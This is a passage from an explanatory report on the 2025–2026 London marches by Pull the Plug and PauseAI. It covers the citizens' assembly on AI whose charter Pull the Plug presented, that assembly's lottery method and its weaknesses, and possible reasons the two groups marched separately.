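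The marchers' fears overlapped more than the organisers' demands did. Kumar reports worries about jobs, inequality and machines' growing influence over people's lives. Giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the procession. But the slogan "Stop AI before it stops us" would have suited PauseAI's march just as well.

### The citizens' assembly on AI

Pull the Plug ended the December march with a people's assembly, as the coalition had done in February. This time it invited participants to consider a document, the "democratic people's mandate" from what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

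House of the People probably ran that assembly. The invitation does not name the organiser, but House of the People's website lists a sitting on AI and a charter that came out of it. Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025) describes House of the People as an initiative of Assemble, the group that ran the discussion in the church hall. If House of the People did run the assembly, this part of the February alliance lasted, because Pull the Plug had promised to set up an assembly if the government would not, and one of its partners did so.

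Assemble gathered opinions in two ways. It held open meetings around Britain and Ireland, such as the one advertised in its *Belfast Assembly on AI and Data Centres*, where anyone could help write a community charter. It also gathered them through House of the People, whose members were chosen by lottery. According to House of the People's entry form, the lottery was weighted so that members would resemble the population in age, region, gender, income, ethnicity and disability. The organisers paid for food and accommodation and subsidised travel, which made it easier for people on low incomes to attend.

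The form listed the assembly's second sitting for 19 to 22 February 2026, ending six days before the King's Cross march. The organisers probably postponed it, because no one who described the march mentioned an assembly that had just finished, and Pull the Plug was still presenting the results as new in December.

The weakness of this lottery is that people had to enter it themselves. Most official assemblies start by writing to thousands of randomly chosen households, which reaches people who have never heard of the organisers. House of the People drew from people who had come across the project and liked it enough to apply. Weighting the sample to include enough pensioners would not correct for a shortage of people who trust Google.

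More than 1,000 people applied for the 85 places at the first sitting, in July 2025, and a grassroots movement set the programme. House of the People reports that over 85 per cent of members agreed on the top priorities, including the divisive one of cutting ties with Israel. This suggests that many members, or the invited experts, already leaned that way. A minister who disliked the charter on AI could raise the same doubt about it.

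The assembly was also not binding, although Pull the Plug's most important demand was that it should be. Assemble planned to use its charter like a petition, to put pressure on politicians. The claim that the assembly was the first is debatable, since Liverpool had held a local one earlier.

A charter from the assembly calling for a pause would have given PauseAI's demand some democratic backing and the two groups an obvious reason to march together again, while one rejecting a pause would have forced them to disagree in public.

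### Whether the groups had fallen out

The reports of the two autumn marches contain no sign that the groups supported each other's event. Anadolu Ajansı names only PauseAI in its report on the November march, and Mills names only Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion as organisers of the December one. Pull the Plug did invite "any and all organisations" concerned about AI, so PauseAI's members were free to come, and some people probably went to both marches.

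None of the reports explains why the groups marched separately or mentions a quarrel. The groups had agreed to only one joint march, in February, so neither broke an agreement by marching separately. Their similar routes are not evidence of cooperation, because many London protests end at Downing Street.

The most likely explanation is that each group needed the other less. After September PauseAI could expect to draw a large crowd by itself, and a march of its own would avoid the complaints that philh and others had made about the speeches. Pull the Plug had found a partner in Extinction Rebellion, which Lurken had co-founded and has far more experience of organising marches.

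Politics may have contributed. PauseAI UK describes itself as strictly non-partisan, and a march with a climate bloc and an anti-racist bloc, organised with a group known for blocking roads, would have made that harder to believe. Pull the Plug also had good reason to stay away from PauseAI, since warnings about extinction annoy some of the people it wants to recruit. Both motives are plausible, but nobody from either group has publicly confirmed them.

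Even if nobody went to both marches, their combined turnout would be fewer than 2,000, which is small for London, so the groups did not lose a large crowd by marching separately. Each group could put its own demand to the government without a partner asking for something else, and AI protesters reached Downing Street twice in two weeks. In the weeks before the marches, Huck published an article that treated campaigners against extinction, job losses and data centres as parts of one growing resistance. Readers who saw them that way may not have noticed that the alliance had lapsed.
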